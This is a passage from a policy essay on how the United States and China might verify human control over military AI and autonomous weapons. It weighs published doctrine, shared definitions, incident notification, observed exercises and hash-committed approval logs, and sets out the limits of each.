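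War also creates pressure to change modes. CSIS writes that most drones in Ukraine still depend on a continuous link to an operator, and that jamming can make them useless. A military that expects jamming has good reason to install software that can finish an attack without the operator, even if it intends to keep a person in charge whenever the link works. CSIS also counts three to six people behind each small attack drone, which is too many for a military to run thousands at once.

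### Possible checks and their limits

Publishing doctrine is the easiest check, because each government can do it alone. It shows what a government is prepared to defend in public, and changes in the text can serve as a warning. Chinese scholars read the American documents. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) appeared less than three weeks after Trump's June memorandum and reported that the memorandum instructed the armed forces to adopt AI faster. If China published its own version of Directive 3000.09, American officials would at least know which decisions it reserves for people.

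A military's doctrine cannot show what its forces do. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not say which weapons had gone through its review. A legislative provision listed by the Emerging Technology Observatory calls for officials to tell Congress within 30 days when they waive the requirements of Directive 3000.09, but lets them classify part of the notice. The public can also learn of a practice years after it begins. Just Security reported that a book published in March 2026 revealed that the US military had used Maven in targeting since at least 2019.

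The two governments need agreed definitions to know whether they are arguing about the same conduct, and they currently have none. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* found that people routinely confuse the existing terms even in American discussions. Agreeing on a single abstract definition could take years, so officials might do better to exchange answers about particular cases, such as whether a swarm may choose which ships to attack inside an area that a commander has marked. They could do the same for early warning in the nuclear risk dialogue that Arms Control Today described. These answers would expose disagreements before a crisis, but would provide no evidence that either side was telling the truth.

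Notifying each other of incidents could give the two sides something closer to evidence. Wang reported before the May summit that Chinese analysts expected the presidents to focus on channels for military AI risks, so Beijing may be receptive. The incident channel agreed in September could carry these notifications if the two governments extended it to weapons. Promptly admitting that a drone had fired because of a software fault might prevent retaliation, and would also reveal that the drone could fire without approval.

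But the accused side would control what the other learned. In September 2024 China told the United States in advance that it would test a long-range missile over the Pacific. The United States could use its sensors to check the flight against that notice, but outsiders can't check a report of a software fault against the software. A government could also blame a fault for an attack it had ordered. A lack of reports could mean that nothing had gone wrong or that nobody had admitted it.

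Each side could observe the other's exercises. Chinese observers at an American command post could see how officers respond when an AI system reports an attack that isn't happening, and whether anyone challenges it. The hosts could also jam the radio links to their drones to see whether they turn back, which would show that they need an operator. Drones that kept attacking would not need one, though a person might have approved their targets before take-off, as happens with a cruise missile. Intelligence agencies can sometimes observe this from a distance without an invitation.

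Hosts could rehearse a careful procedure for visitors and use a faster one in war. Neither country would open a real nuclear command exercise to the other, so observers could do little to check the Lima affirmation beyond watching simulations with invented forces. Access also depends on politics. The United States invited China's navy to its large Pacific exercise in 2014 and 2016, but withdrew its invitation to the 2018 exercise over the South China Sea.

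Approval logs come closest to recording human control itself. A log would show what the software recommended, what data it used, who approved the attack and how long that person took. The Senate committee's draft would require part of this. American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military site. A log could have helped investigators find out where the label came from and whether anyone had questioned it.

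The researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that militaries could keep such records secret while making them hard to falsify. Each side would run its log through a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and give the string to an outside body or to the other side. The string reveals practically nothing about the log, but changing even one entry later would produce a different string. After a disputed attack, the owner would hand over the log for that hour, and investigators would run the formula again to check whether the strings matched.

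A match would prove that nobody had altered the log since sending the string, but not that the log was complete or that a person, rather than a script using an officer's password, had pressed the button. A military could leave some weapons out of the system or refuse to open the log when an attack was embarrassing. Even a complete and genuine log might show one officer approving 400 targets in an hour, an average of nine seconds each, and the two governments might disagree about whether that was what their presidents had meant.
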